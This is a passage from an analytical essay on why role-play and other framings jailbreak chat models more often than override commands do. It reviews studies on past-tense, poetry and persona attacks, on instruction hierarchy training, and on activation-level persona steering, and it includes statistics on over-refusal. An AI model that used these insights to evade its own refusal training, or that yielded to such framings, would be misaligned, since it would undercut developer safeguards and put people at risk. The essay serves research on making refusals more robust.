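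They also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested the model on the other 50 and measured over-refusal, the share of 100 borderline but harmless requests that it declined.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
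| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This is what we would expect from the similarity rule. Refusals spread to past-tense requests that the model had not trained on, and also to harmless requests on similar topics. The result is from an old model, but it shows fairly directly that training on examples in the missing form can close a gap in refusals.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that refusal training in English often carries over to other languages, although it failed to carry over to another tense. To a reader, changing a prompt's language alters it much more than changing its tense. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but differently across tenses. If they are right, people can't judge what refusal training covers just by looking at the prompts.

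In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model convert 1,200 harmful prompts into poems and sent both versions to 25 models from nine companies. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08 per cent for prose to 43.07 per cent for verse. Each prompt got one attempt, so repeated tries can't explain the difference.

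The average increase varied widely between companies. It was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models, 7 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. These figures are hard to reconcile with the title's description of the method as universal. Verse was a serious weakness in only some models, so that weakness can't be an unavoidable result of training a model on more text than refusals. The study doesn't establish what the companies with more resistant models did differently, but they might have used broader refusal training or a filter.

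In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, several of the same researchers (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause by adding and removing features of verse in 30 pairs of prompts for one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B. No single poetic device explained the effect. In seven cases, adding rhyme to a prose prompt turned a refusal into an unsafe answer, but the researchers traced this to the words the rhyme had displaced. They concluded that verse works partly by avoiding explicit terms that refusal training has taught the model to react to.

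This supports the idea that refusals depend on familiar wording, although the evidence comes from only 30 pairs and one model. The result is hard to apply to role-play, because verse replaces the telltale words, whereas a role-play framing by itself keeps them. Many people who write a role-play probably also reword the request, so some of role-play's success may come from the rewording. A fair test would put the same request, word for word, inside the story and outside it.

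Known techniques may also work better in combination. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined them and raised the success rate on OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b from 14.3 to 71.4 per cent. These percentages are imprecise because they represent one and five of only seven categories of harm. Shida and colleagues argue that the model had learned to resist each technique separately but not together. They also suggest that combined techniques overload the model's reasoning, and their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

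### Models that resist unfamiliar combinations

The leaderboard results from Timm and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the view. In June and July 2026 they tested 1,500 combinations of their building blocks on products from four companies, using requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one subject area.

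They found 448 such combinations for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. No developer can have trained on more than a tiny fraction of 100 million possible prompts. If refusal training worked only on near copies of its examples, many of the 1,500 combinations should have worked against every model.

The test's design weakens this conclusion. Timm and colleagues tested complete products, which may include separate filters, so the resistance of the two best models may not come from refusal training alone. The 75 per cent threshold is also high, and a combination that worked on half of the requests would not have counted. Finally, weapons and cyberattacks are the subjects on which companies have spent the most effort. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 were much worse on psychological manipulation and white-collar crime, which would make sense if developers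 had collected fewer refusal examples on those subjects.

### Whether unfamiliar override commands get through

If training coverage explains the puzzle, training on a wider range of framings should also make role-play less successful, as training on past-tense examples did for past-tense questions. Override commands should also work when their wording is unlike anything in the training data, since on this view they differ from other attacks only in that developers have seen so many of them.

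The best available evidence on new override wordings comes from OpenAI. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction hierarchy, the order of authority that models are trained to apply to instructions. In each task, a higher-authority message sets a simple rule, such as answering only in a certain format or never revealing a PIN. The model then receives a lower-authority message designed to make it break the rule. A short program checks whether the model followed the rule, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

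Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini on these tasks, with a bonus for success, and let them revise their attempts. The testers eventually got the model to break the rule in 36.2 per cent of the tasks. They made about 33 attempts per task, and only 1.5 per cent of attempts succeeded. So freshly written attempts to override a rule sometimes succeed, as the coverage view predicts, but most fail.

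Guo and colleagues then trained the same model on conflicts that another model kept rewriting to defeat it. Afterwards, human testers broke the rule in 11.7 per cent of tasks, even though they made more attempts per task than before (about 52). The trained model also did better against kinds of attack left out of its training. This counts against the narrow view that a model resists only what it has seen, but it fits the similarity rule, under which training can spread to anything the network treats as related.

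Training on trivial rules apparently also helped the model apply a written safety policy. The training tasks involved no harmful requests, because a program can't reliably grade those. Yet when the researchers put the policy in the system prompt and tested the model on difficult conversations about harmful subjects, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent.

Still, this is an imperfect test of the prediction. The testers could use any approach they liked, including role-play, and Guo and colleagues don't report how many successes came from override commands. The tasks also gave the model a written rule for testers to override, whereas safety refusals are trained into the weights. New override wordings would probably work less often against trained refusals, but these results don't show how much less.

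### Recognising harm and still answering

Mismatched generalisation explains compliance most convincingly when the model seems not to detect that a request is harmful. But a model may detect the harm and still comply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw signs of this in o1-preview and o1-mini, early OpenAI models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. In successful attacks, the summary of the reasoning included a note that the past-tense question might be harmful, but the model often answered on the grounds that the question was about history.

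That looks more like a bad decision than a gap in coverage. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) draws a similar distinction for conflicts between instructions: a model may miss the relevant instruction, misjudge which one has priority, or reason correctly and still give an answer that breaks the rule. More examples of unfamiliar wording would help most with missed instructions, but it's less clear that they would help a model that has already reached the right conclusion.

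Supporters of the coverage view can answer that recognising harm and refusing are separate behaviours. A model could have learned to recognise harm broadly from pre-training but to refuse only in certain contexts. On this account, the o1 models recognised the possible harm because their pre-training data contained a great deal about it, but their refusal training had not connected that recognition to refusal when the question was historical. The formula is compatible with this account because it describes only how the chance of a refusal changes, whether or not the model has recognised harm.

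The answer preserves the theory but makes it less informative. If a model can recognise harm in a role-play and still not refuse, unfamiliar wording alone doesn't explain the failure. We also need to know why that particular context weakens the link between recognition and refusal, and we can't learn that from the number of stories missing from the training data.

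## The view that an override announces an attack while role-play resembles ordinary work

A fictional framing might make a model less likely to refuse a request it recognises as harmful, because most people who ask for stories mean no harm. A crime novelist needs a convincing murderer, but hardly anyone tells a chat model to abandon its ethics before asking for something innocent. If developers reward a model for helping the novelist and for refusing requests that come with such an instruction, it will learn to treat the two differently.

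On this view, role-play attacks work because the model has seen a great many story requests in training, and nearly all of them were requests it should help with. The coverage view instead assumes that the model has seen too few stories it should refuse.

### The argument in three steps

The argument starts from the claim that override commands have few honest uses. People do cancel instructions for good reasons, as when someone asks for a French translation and then decides on Spanish. In their work on instruction conflicts, Guo and colleagues gave a monitoring model rules that allow for this by letting a later instruction replace an earlier one from the same source. But honest users rarely need to cancel limits that somebody else set. A security tester or a curious student might try it, but a refusal is only a small inconvenience to them, since anyone with a harmless request can delete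 the command and ask again.

Developers train models to handle fiction, acting and professional scenarios well. A novelist, a nurse who asks about overdoses, or a company that trains its staff to spot fraud needs to include that context to get a useful answer. Refusing all such requests would be over-refusal on a large scale.

The last step concerns what training does with this difference. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for answering a harmless request, 0 for refusing any request and −λ for answering a harmful one. If *p* is the chance that a request is harmful, the average reward for answering is

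(1 − *p*) − λ*p*

which is above zero only when *p* < 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, the model does best to refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 10 per cent. Real reward models are more complicated, but training of this general kind should make a model sensitive to features of a prompt that predict harm. An override command is short, easy to recognise and rarely innocent, so it makes a good feature. A fictional frame makes a poor one.

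### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. An override command appears in 20 per cent of harmful requests and 0.01 per cent of harmless ones, while a fictional frame appears in 20 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a request with a given feature is harmful:

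P(harmful | feature) = P(feature | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(feature)

For a million requests, this works out as follows.

| Requests | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| With an override command | 200 | about 100 | about 67% |
| With a fictional frame | 200 | 49,950 | about 0.4% |

Override commands and fictional framings are equally common in harmful requests, so the difference comes entirely from how often they appear in harmless ones. With the 10 per cent threshold, the model should refuse requests that contain override commands and answer those framed as fiction. Refusing every override command would block two harmful requests for each harmless one, while refusing all fiction would block about 250 harmless requests for each harmful one.

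The model therefore has to judge fictional requests by what the user is asking for. Suppose half of the harmful requests are for exact, usable instructions, but only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones are. That leaves 100 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones, so the chance that such a request is harmful is 67 per cent, as high as for the override commands.

The threshold also depends on how bad the harm would be. If λ were above about 250, the fictional frame alone would justify a refusal. Few developers would want a model to refuse on that basis to prevent burglary, but some might for weapons that could kill thousands. This may partly explain why Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation and white-collar crime in Franco's tests, although the coverage view can explain that too.

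### Why a story would make a refusal less likely

The example explains why a fictional frame isn't enough to justify a refusal, but not why adding one would turn a refusal into an answer. In the invented numbers, fictional frames are four times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, so adding one should make a request seem slightly more likely to be harmful. In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and templates had the opposite effect.

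The view can explain that only if the frame changes what the request implies. Suppose 200 people ask how burglars get past a certain alarm, and 100 of them are burglars. Ten of the burglars and 40 of the others say they are writing a novel. Among those who mention a novel, the chance of harm is 10 in 50, or 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the whole group. A model with a threshold between those figures would refuse the plain question but answer those who mention a novel, and it would usually be right.

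But anyone can mention a novel. If 80 of the burglars learn to do so, the chance that a request mentioning one is harmful rises to 80 in 120, or 67 per cent, and a model trained on the old pattern will go on answering. Override commands could instead become a weaker sign of harm. If harmful users gave them up because they fail, so that harmful requests containing one fell from 200 to 2 per million requests, only about 2 per cent of requests with an override command would be harmful. Refusing them all would still block few harmless requests, because harmless requests rarely contain one.

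The model's response depends on how often these patterns occur in its training data, which may not resemble real use. A developer could include enough harmful role-plays to make a model more likely to refuse stories in general, as Anthropic may have done with Claude v1.3.

### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues proposed a related conflict, competing objectives, as a cause of jailbreaks alongside mismatched generalisation. A jailbreak that exploits competing objectives works by making a refusal a poor reply by the standards of text prediction and instruction-following.

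They traced the conflict to the quantity that training tries to maximise. For InstructGPT, it has roughly this form:

reward − β × (departure from the starting model) + γ × (fit to pre-training text)

The reward term reflects people's preferences, including any preference for refusals. The other two terms keep the model close to its earlier state and good at predicting ordinary text, so they can push it to answer when the reward term pushes it to refuse. Wei and colleagues therefore expected the conflict to persist in larger models.

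Their experiments on GPT-4 give this some support. When the prompt told the model to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement, it gave harmful answers to 7 of 32 requests, compared with 2 when the prompt called for a plain greeting instead. When the prompt banned the usual wording of refusals, GPT-4 gave 8 harmful answers, and when the prompt reversed the ban, it gave none. Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers in the first test and 5 in the second. The numbers are small and the models old, but the comparisons are useful because they change only the instruction expected to matter.

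Role-play can create a similar conflict without any such instructions, because playing a part well requires staying in character, and refusing usually breaks character. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates competing objectives with a harmful request presented as an educational one.

Competing objectives alone can't explain why role-play might work where an override command fails. An override command is also an instruction, so training to follow instructions should favour obeying it too. The explanation must add that training treated the two kinds of instruction differently. It has often rewarded models for playing a character well, but presumably seldom for dropping their limits when a user told them to.

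### Training an order of authority

OpenAI has also trained models directly to resist override commands. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user, then text from tools such as a web browser. A lower-ranking instruction counts as aligned if it fits the higher-ranking ones, and misaligned if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

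The researchers built the two kinds of training example in opposite ways. For aligned instructions, a model wrote a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. The researchers placed the parts at different ranks and trained the target model to reply as if it had received the whole request.

To create training examples of misaligned instructions, a model wrote system messages with rules, such as never to give legal advice, and then user messages designed to trick a model into breaking them. The training answer was either what the model would have said without seeing the user's message or a reply that a second model had checked against the rule. In one example of a narrower task, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is an instruction to do something else. The correct reply lists the verbs in that instruction.

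Wallace and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples, and compared it with a copy trained only on the ordinary data. They report that defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30 per cent, although they had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the new data.

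This result may mean the model learned that certain kinds of wording signal an attack wherever they appear, which is close to what this view predicts. It also looks like evidence that a ranking of instructions can generalise to refusals, but two details favour the first explanation. The jailbreak tests put the jailbreak in the system message, where the ranking gives it the highest authority, so ranking instructions by source alone would not have led the model to resist it. Wallace and colleagues also mention training the model to refuse when a user assigns it the DAN persona, so the training data weren't entirely free of jailbreaks.

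### Later training and its failures

In their 2026 follow-up, Guo and colleagues raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Part of the training set was harmless requests that an attacking model had reworded to look forbidden, and refusing one counted as a failure. The researchers also trained a version of the model without these requests.

| Average score (higher is better) | With harmless look-alikes | Without them |
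|---|---|---|
| Resisting conflicting instructions | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Avoiding over-refusal | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness in safety tests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

Leaving the harmless look-alikes out of training made the model slightly more resistant to attacks but considerably less helpful, so a company that wants people to use its product would probably include them. The result supports the last step of the argument, because the model got much better at telling attacks from look-alikes when training rewarded both resisting the attacks and helping with the look-alikes.

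Other researchers have built the training examples differently. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes prompting the model to reason before it answers about how the system's and user's instructions relate. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of text-processing instructions, and a program carries out each instruction to produce the preferred and rejected replies.

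Models still make mistakes when applying the ranking of authority they were trained to follow. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests on coding tasks with 6, 8 and 12 levels of authority and from zero to 11 conflicts. Every model's accuracy fell as the levels increased, and more reasoning seemed unlikely to fix this. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking more from a text's style than from its label. If models are this unreliable about authority and still resist most override commands, they are probably reacting in part to familiar signs of an attack.

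### When there is no conflict to detect

Guo and colleagues define the ranking formally, and their definition shows why it may not help much with role-play. Start with *B*₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the sources from the highest authority to the lowest. If the instructions from source *i* permit the replies in the set *C*ᵢ, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets

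*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

In other words, the model follows a lower-ranking instruction whenever some reply would satisfy both it and everything that ranks above it.

Suppose a system message forbids help with malicious software. If a user tells the model to ignore that rule and write some, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model disregards the user's. If a user asks for a story about a hacker, any story without working code satisfies both, and the model should write one. The instructions conflict only if the user insists on working code, and they would conflict in the same way without the story. Ranking system messages above user messages therefore gives the model no reason to object to the role-play itself.

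If the system message is empty, nothing ranks above the user, and the definition permits even the override command. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. The hierarchy therefore explains resistance to override commands best when an earlier instruction states the rule the user is trying to cancel.

A written rule may help with role-play too, because it gives the model something to check the content against. Guo and colleagues measured a drop in unsafe behaviour with such a rule in place, but they don't report role-play results separately, so the size of any benefit there is unknown.

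### What developers ask of their models

Developers' documents leave much of this to the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed empowering users and preventing serious harm as separate aims. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explained that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the revised document, OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A user may therefore ask for fiction or assign a persona, but can't remove OpenAI's boundaries by declaring that they no longer apply. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. This resembles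 the reasoning in the alarm example, where the mention of a novel is evidence about why someone is asking.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That would be a weakness for role-play, where the difficult cases matter most.

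Anthropic's equivalent, which it uses in training, is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A model trained this way must still judge most role-plays case by case.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

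### Whether models refuse harmless requests with an override command

If models treat an override command as a sign of an attack, they should sometimes refuse harmless requests that contain one. Maple and colleagues suggest that such refusals could partly explain why some models were safer under attack than at baseline. A clean experiment would add only an override command to harmless requests and count the refusals. Three published tests come fairly close, though each mixes override commands with other features.

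Wei and colleagues put the same harmless question, about the name of a mythical creature, in each of their jailbreaks. Four of the jailbreaks were role-play prompts that also told the model to be immoral or ignore its policies. GPT-4 answered the question in all four, but Claude v1.3 failed to answer it in two.

Inside one of the four prompts, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers to the 32 harmful requests but still answered the harmless question, so it seems to have judged the request rather than the prompt around it. Claude v1.3 answered neither the harmful requests nor the harmless question inside the same prompt, which suggests that it was reacting to the surrounding prompt. But a single harmless question is weak evidence for either conclusion.

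Wallace and colleagues provide better support for the prediction. They combined harmless requests with jailbreaks that users had shared on a website, and the model with hierarchy training refused these more often than the comparison model did. They also tested harmless requests that merely sounded malicious, without a jailbreak, and didn't list these among the tasks where the trained model got worse. So the extra refusals seem to have come from the jailbreak wording rather than from alarming subjects. However, the shared jailbreaks often combined role-play with an override command, and the test can't show which of the two caused the refusals.

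In the most recent of the three tests, Guo and colleagues changed the higher-ranking rule so that it no longer conflicted with the user's message. For example, a system message might now say that the model may reveal a PIN. After the extra training, GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 79 to 100 per cent on the set of these harmless tasks that resembled the training data, and fell from 91 to 90 per cent on the other set.

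GPT-5-Mini therefore got most of these harmless tasks right even before the extra training, so its behaviour doesn't fit a blanket rule against anything that looks like an override. It could still fit a weaker version of the prediction, in which an override command makes a refusal more likely but not certain. In the invented numbers, about a third of the requests with override commands were harmless, so a model that can read the rest of the prompt should also treat the command as only partial evidence of an attack.

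### Judging the content inside the frame

The view is harder to reconcile with the fact that developers already ask models to judge the content inside a frame. A model that did this well would write the novelist's scene but leave out instructions that would work. Most stories are harmless, which explains why a model agrees to a role-play but not why it then gives harmful help within it.

A defender of this view can answer that content is harder to judge inside a role-play, both for the model and for the people and programs that grade its answers in training. How much technical detail a scene needs is partly a matter of taste. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks because it can be subjective whether a reply to one is acceptable, and they worried that a model would exploit an automated judge's mistakes. If graders sometimes reward a harmful passage because it is good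 fiction, training will teach the model to write more passages like it. Override commands cause less of this confusion because the grader rarely has a good scene to weigh against the harm.

If this view is right, a framing should work better the more plausible it makes an innocent purpose, which researchers could test by holding the request constant. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 fit this prediction, since he linked its failures to believable professional settings. The science-fiction template in the study by Nguyen and colleagues fits less well. A far-fetched story gives little reason to think the user has an innocent use for real instructions, yet the template often succeeded when a language model graded the replies. The small models in that study may have learned a crude rule that fiction is harmless. If not, something besides the user's apparent purpose must have affected them, possibly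 the role itself.

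## The view that refusal belongs to the assistant character

The third explanation is that refusal is a habit of one character, the helpful, rule-following assistant that a chat model presents by default. The model can also write as other characters, such as a pirate or a hostage negotiator, but developers have mostly trained it to refuse while writing as the assistant. An "ignore previous instructions" command is still addressed to the assistant, so the model declines it like any other improper request. A role-play framing asks the model to write as a different character, who may not have the habit of refusing.

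### One model, many speakers

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) started from the fact that a base model continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a script in which a polite AI answers questions, the most likely continuation is another polite answer. A developer can therefore turn a base model into a simple chatbot by placing such a script, hidden from the user, before the conversation.

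The user's messages then become part of the script, and a long conversation can add to or overwrite the developer's short description of the character. The model can also draw on many other characters from the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training data. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a part in advance.

"Role Play with Large Language Models" uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a chatbot differs from a person. A person picks an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without picking an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. In the same way, the chatbot never settles on a single character, and each new message narrows or shifts the range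 of characters that fit the conversation.

On this account, the model has no true self for a jailbreak to expose ("it is role-play all the way down"), so a successful jailbreak shows only that a model trained on all kinds of human writing can produce unpleasant characters as well as pleasant ones.

Shanahan and colleagues chose to focus on base models, before any reinforcement learning. Their account explains why a model can speak as other characters, but not how firmly later training holds it to the default one.

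### How training selects the assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that later training mostly refines one character out of the many that the model learned to simulate in pre-training. Formally, they treat pre-training as producing a probability distribution over characters. Each later training example is then evidence about the assistant, making characters who would have given that reply more probable and others less so. Because the result is still a distribution, the text of a conversation can shift it again.

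Applied to refusals, this suggests a simple formula:

P(refusal | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(refusal | character, prompt)

where the sum runs over all the characters the model might write as. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant refuses a certain harmful request 97 per cent of the time and that other characters refuse it 20 per cent of the time.

| Prompt | Probability of writing as the assistant | Chance of refusal |
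|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 99% | 96% |
| With an override command | 97% | 95% |
| Inside a role-play | 30% | 43% |

In this example, the refusal rate falls by more than half because a different character is probably speaking. Neither the assistant nor the other characters become more willing to help.

An override command does little to change which character the model is playing. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting a model's reply by asking what the assistant would do, and a conscientious person usually won't abandon their principles because a stranger orders them to.

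Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments. When researchers trained models to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The proposed explanation is that someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. The models didn't change in this broader way when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully. If training on a part can leave the assistant's character unchanged, training the assistant to refuse might also leave the parts it plays unchanged, though the experiments did not test this.

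### Finding the assistant inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the activations of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. (They are a different team from Lu, Xu and colleagues, who studied over-refusal.) They drew up 275 roles, from debugger and lawyer to ghost and hive mind, and wrote five instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model discarded answers that were not in role. The team then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to represent each role as a point in the model's activation space.

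The researchers then looked for the line along which these points differed most. It was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. To measure this property directly, the researchers subtracted one average from another, much as others do to find a refusal direction:

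assistant axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation in full role-play)

Much of the axis seems to come from pre-training. Moving the activations of two base models towards the assistant end made the models more often complete descriptions of themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

In the test most relevant to refusals, the team made 1,100 pairs, each combining a harmful question with a published jailbreak persona. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the questions alone. These figures may overstate what an ordinary user could achieve, because the personas were likely to comply and appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their instructions.

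Moving the activations towards the assistant end substantially reduced harmful answers. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often the model still answered, but steered the question towards something harmless. So the assistant character seems to include a broader tendency to avoid harm, and refusing is one part of it. Moving the activations the other way made harmful answers slightly more common, perhaps because the personas had already produced most of the effect they could.

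### Holding a model near the assistant end

Pushing the activations on every token could also disturb ordinary answers, so Lu, Gallagher and colleagues developed a gentler method, activation capping. It changes an activation *h* only when its position along the axis falls below a set minimum τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 10, the formula moves an *h* at 4 along the axis up by 6 and leaves an *h* at 12 unchanged. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the recorded positions, which was roughly the default assistant's average. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

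With the best settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on four tests of ability (following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence) did not drop overall, and some settings raised some scores slightly. But none of the tests measures fiction or acting, the abilities that a cap on role-play seems most likely to damage. The team also chose the settings based on results from these same tests and jailbreaks, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

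A 60 per cent cut from a starting rate between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent would still leave a harmful response rate of 26 to 35 per cent, far above the rate for plain questions. If refusal depended only on being near the assistant end of this axis, holding the model there should have reduced harmful responses more. The axis may be an imperfect measure of the assistant character, as the team acknowledges, or the personas may also work in some other way.

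Harmful answers depend on more than a role's distance from the assistant. In another experiment, Qwen first answered an innocent question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. This counts against the view that refusals fail simply because a framing is unfamiliar, unless the angel's prompts happened to be closer to the refusal data. It fits the idea that the model takes on the morals of whichever character it plays.

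All three models were open-weight, and the team tested them without step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not carry over to the leading models of late 2026.

### Other languages and another direction

The main result has held up in a wider test on one of the same models. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, gave Qwen a well-known persona jailbreak in nine languages, with 315 harmful requests in each. Qwen gave clear and useful help with the harmful requests 51.1 per cent of the time. Steering the model towards the assistant persona reduced this to 22.9 per cent, and steering it away raised it to 57.7 per cent.

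Yoo and colleagues also measured the axis separately in 31 languages. The Spanish version pointed in nearly the same direction as the English one (a cosine similarity of 0.911, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated), but the Swahili version was much less similar (0.378). In every language except English, the model's ordinary state was below the minimum that a cap tuned in English would enforce. Such a cap would therefore alter harmless replies, especially in languages with little training text. The model also starts out closer to the role-playing end of the axis in those languages, and they suggest this may help explain why jailbreaks succeed more often there.

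In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found a direction for a "compliant" persona by comparing the activations of models told to be compliant with those of models told the opposite. Adding this direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B reduced its refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent. However, only 42.2 per cent of the replies complied, and most of the rest were incoherent or leaked only fragments.

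Removing the direction after adding it restored refusals to 96.8 per cent, which Zhong and Li present as their strongest evidence that persona controls refusal. But they removed it at the same layer where they had added it, so this mostly undid their own intervention. Removing it two layers later restored refusals to 85.9 per cent, while removing a random direction there had no effect. This is a somewhat better test, but much of what they removed would still be the vector they had added.

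The angles between the directions are more informative. If refusal belongs to the assistant character, the refusal direction should point towards the assistant end of the axis and the compliant direction away from it. In both models that Zhong and Li tested, the two directions were nearly at right angles to the axis, and their slight tilt was opposite to this prediction. A model can apparently stop refusing while still resembling the assistant. This rules out a simple version of the view, in which the model refuses as the assistant and complies as any other character. The persona selection model is compatible with this result because the assistant itself may be more or less compliant, and the context can affect which kind of assistant the model presents.

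### Models that write like drunk people

In September 2026 the University of New South Wales (UNSW) publicised a study that seemed to show the effect of character vividly. According to the university's announcement, *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots* (Mackey-Laws, 2026), fine-tuning on drunken text made models more likely to leak secrets and answer harmful questions. The paper itself, *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026), first appeared in January. The researchers made models write like drunk people in three ways: by asking them to, by fine-tuning them on about 57,000 messages from websites about drinking, and by rewarding drunk-sounding text through reinforcement learning. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests.

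Reinforcement learning gave attack success rates of 35 to 53 per cent on the three open-weight models. The results for the other two methods and a control appear below. For the control, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations with added typing errors.

| Model | Asked to act drunk | Fine-tuned on drunk text | Fine-tuned on text with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | not tested | not tested |
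| GPT-4 | 21% | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 51% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 63% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 74% | 85% |

The control suggests that fine-tuning itself explains much of the fine-tuned models' results. Fine-tuning on sober text with typos produced nearly four fifths of the drunk text's success rate on the two Llama models, and a higher rate than drunk text on Mistral. Earlier research cited in the paper found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Shetty and colleagues conclude from the differences that surface style alone doesn't cause the harm, but the Mistral result contradicts this. With only 100 requests, gaps of 11 or 13 points could also be partly chance.

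Fine-tuning can't explain the results in the first column, because asking a model to act drunk leaves its weights unchanged. A change of character might explain them, but the prompt also included instructions about how to write. The researchers tested two parts of the prompt separately. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers 45 per cent of the time when asked to act drunk, 35 per cent when asked to be sober but uninhibited, and 26 per cent when asked only to make mistakes. The character view would predict that order. But Llama 2 gave harmful answers most often when asked only to make mistakes, at 44 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for acting drunk and 17 per cent for being sober but uninhibited.

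The paper's jailbreak comparisons give no rate for the unaltered models, so they don't show how much each method added. The judge was also lenient, since a reply could count as a success if it showed willingness and contained some seemingly related information.

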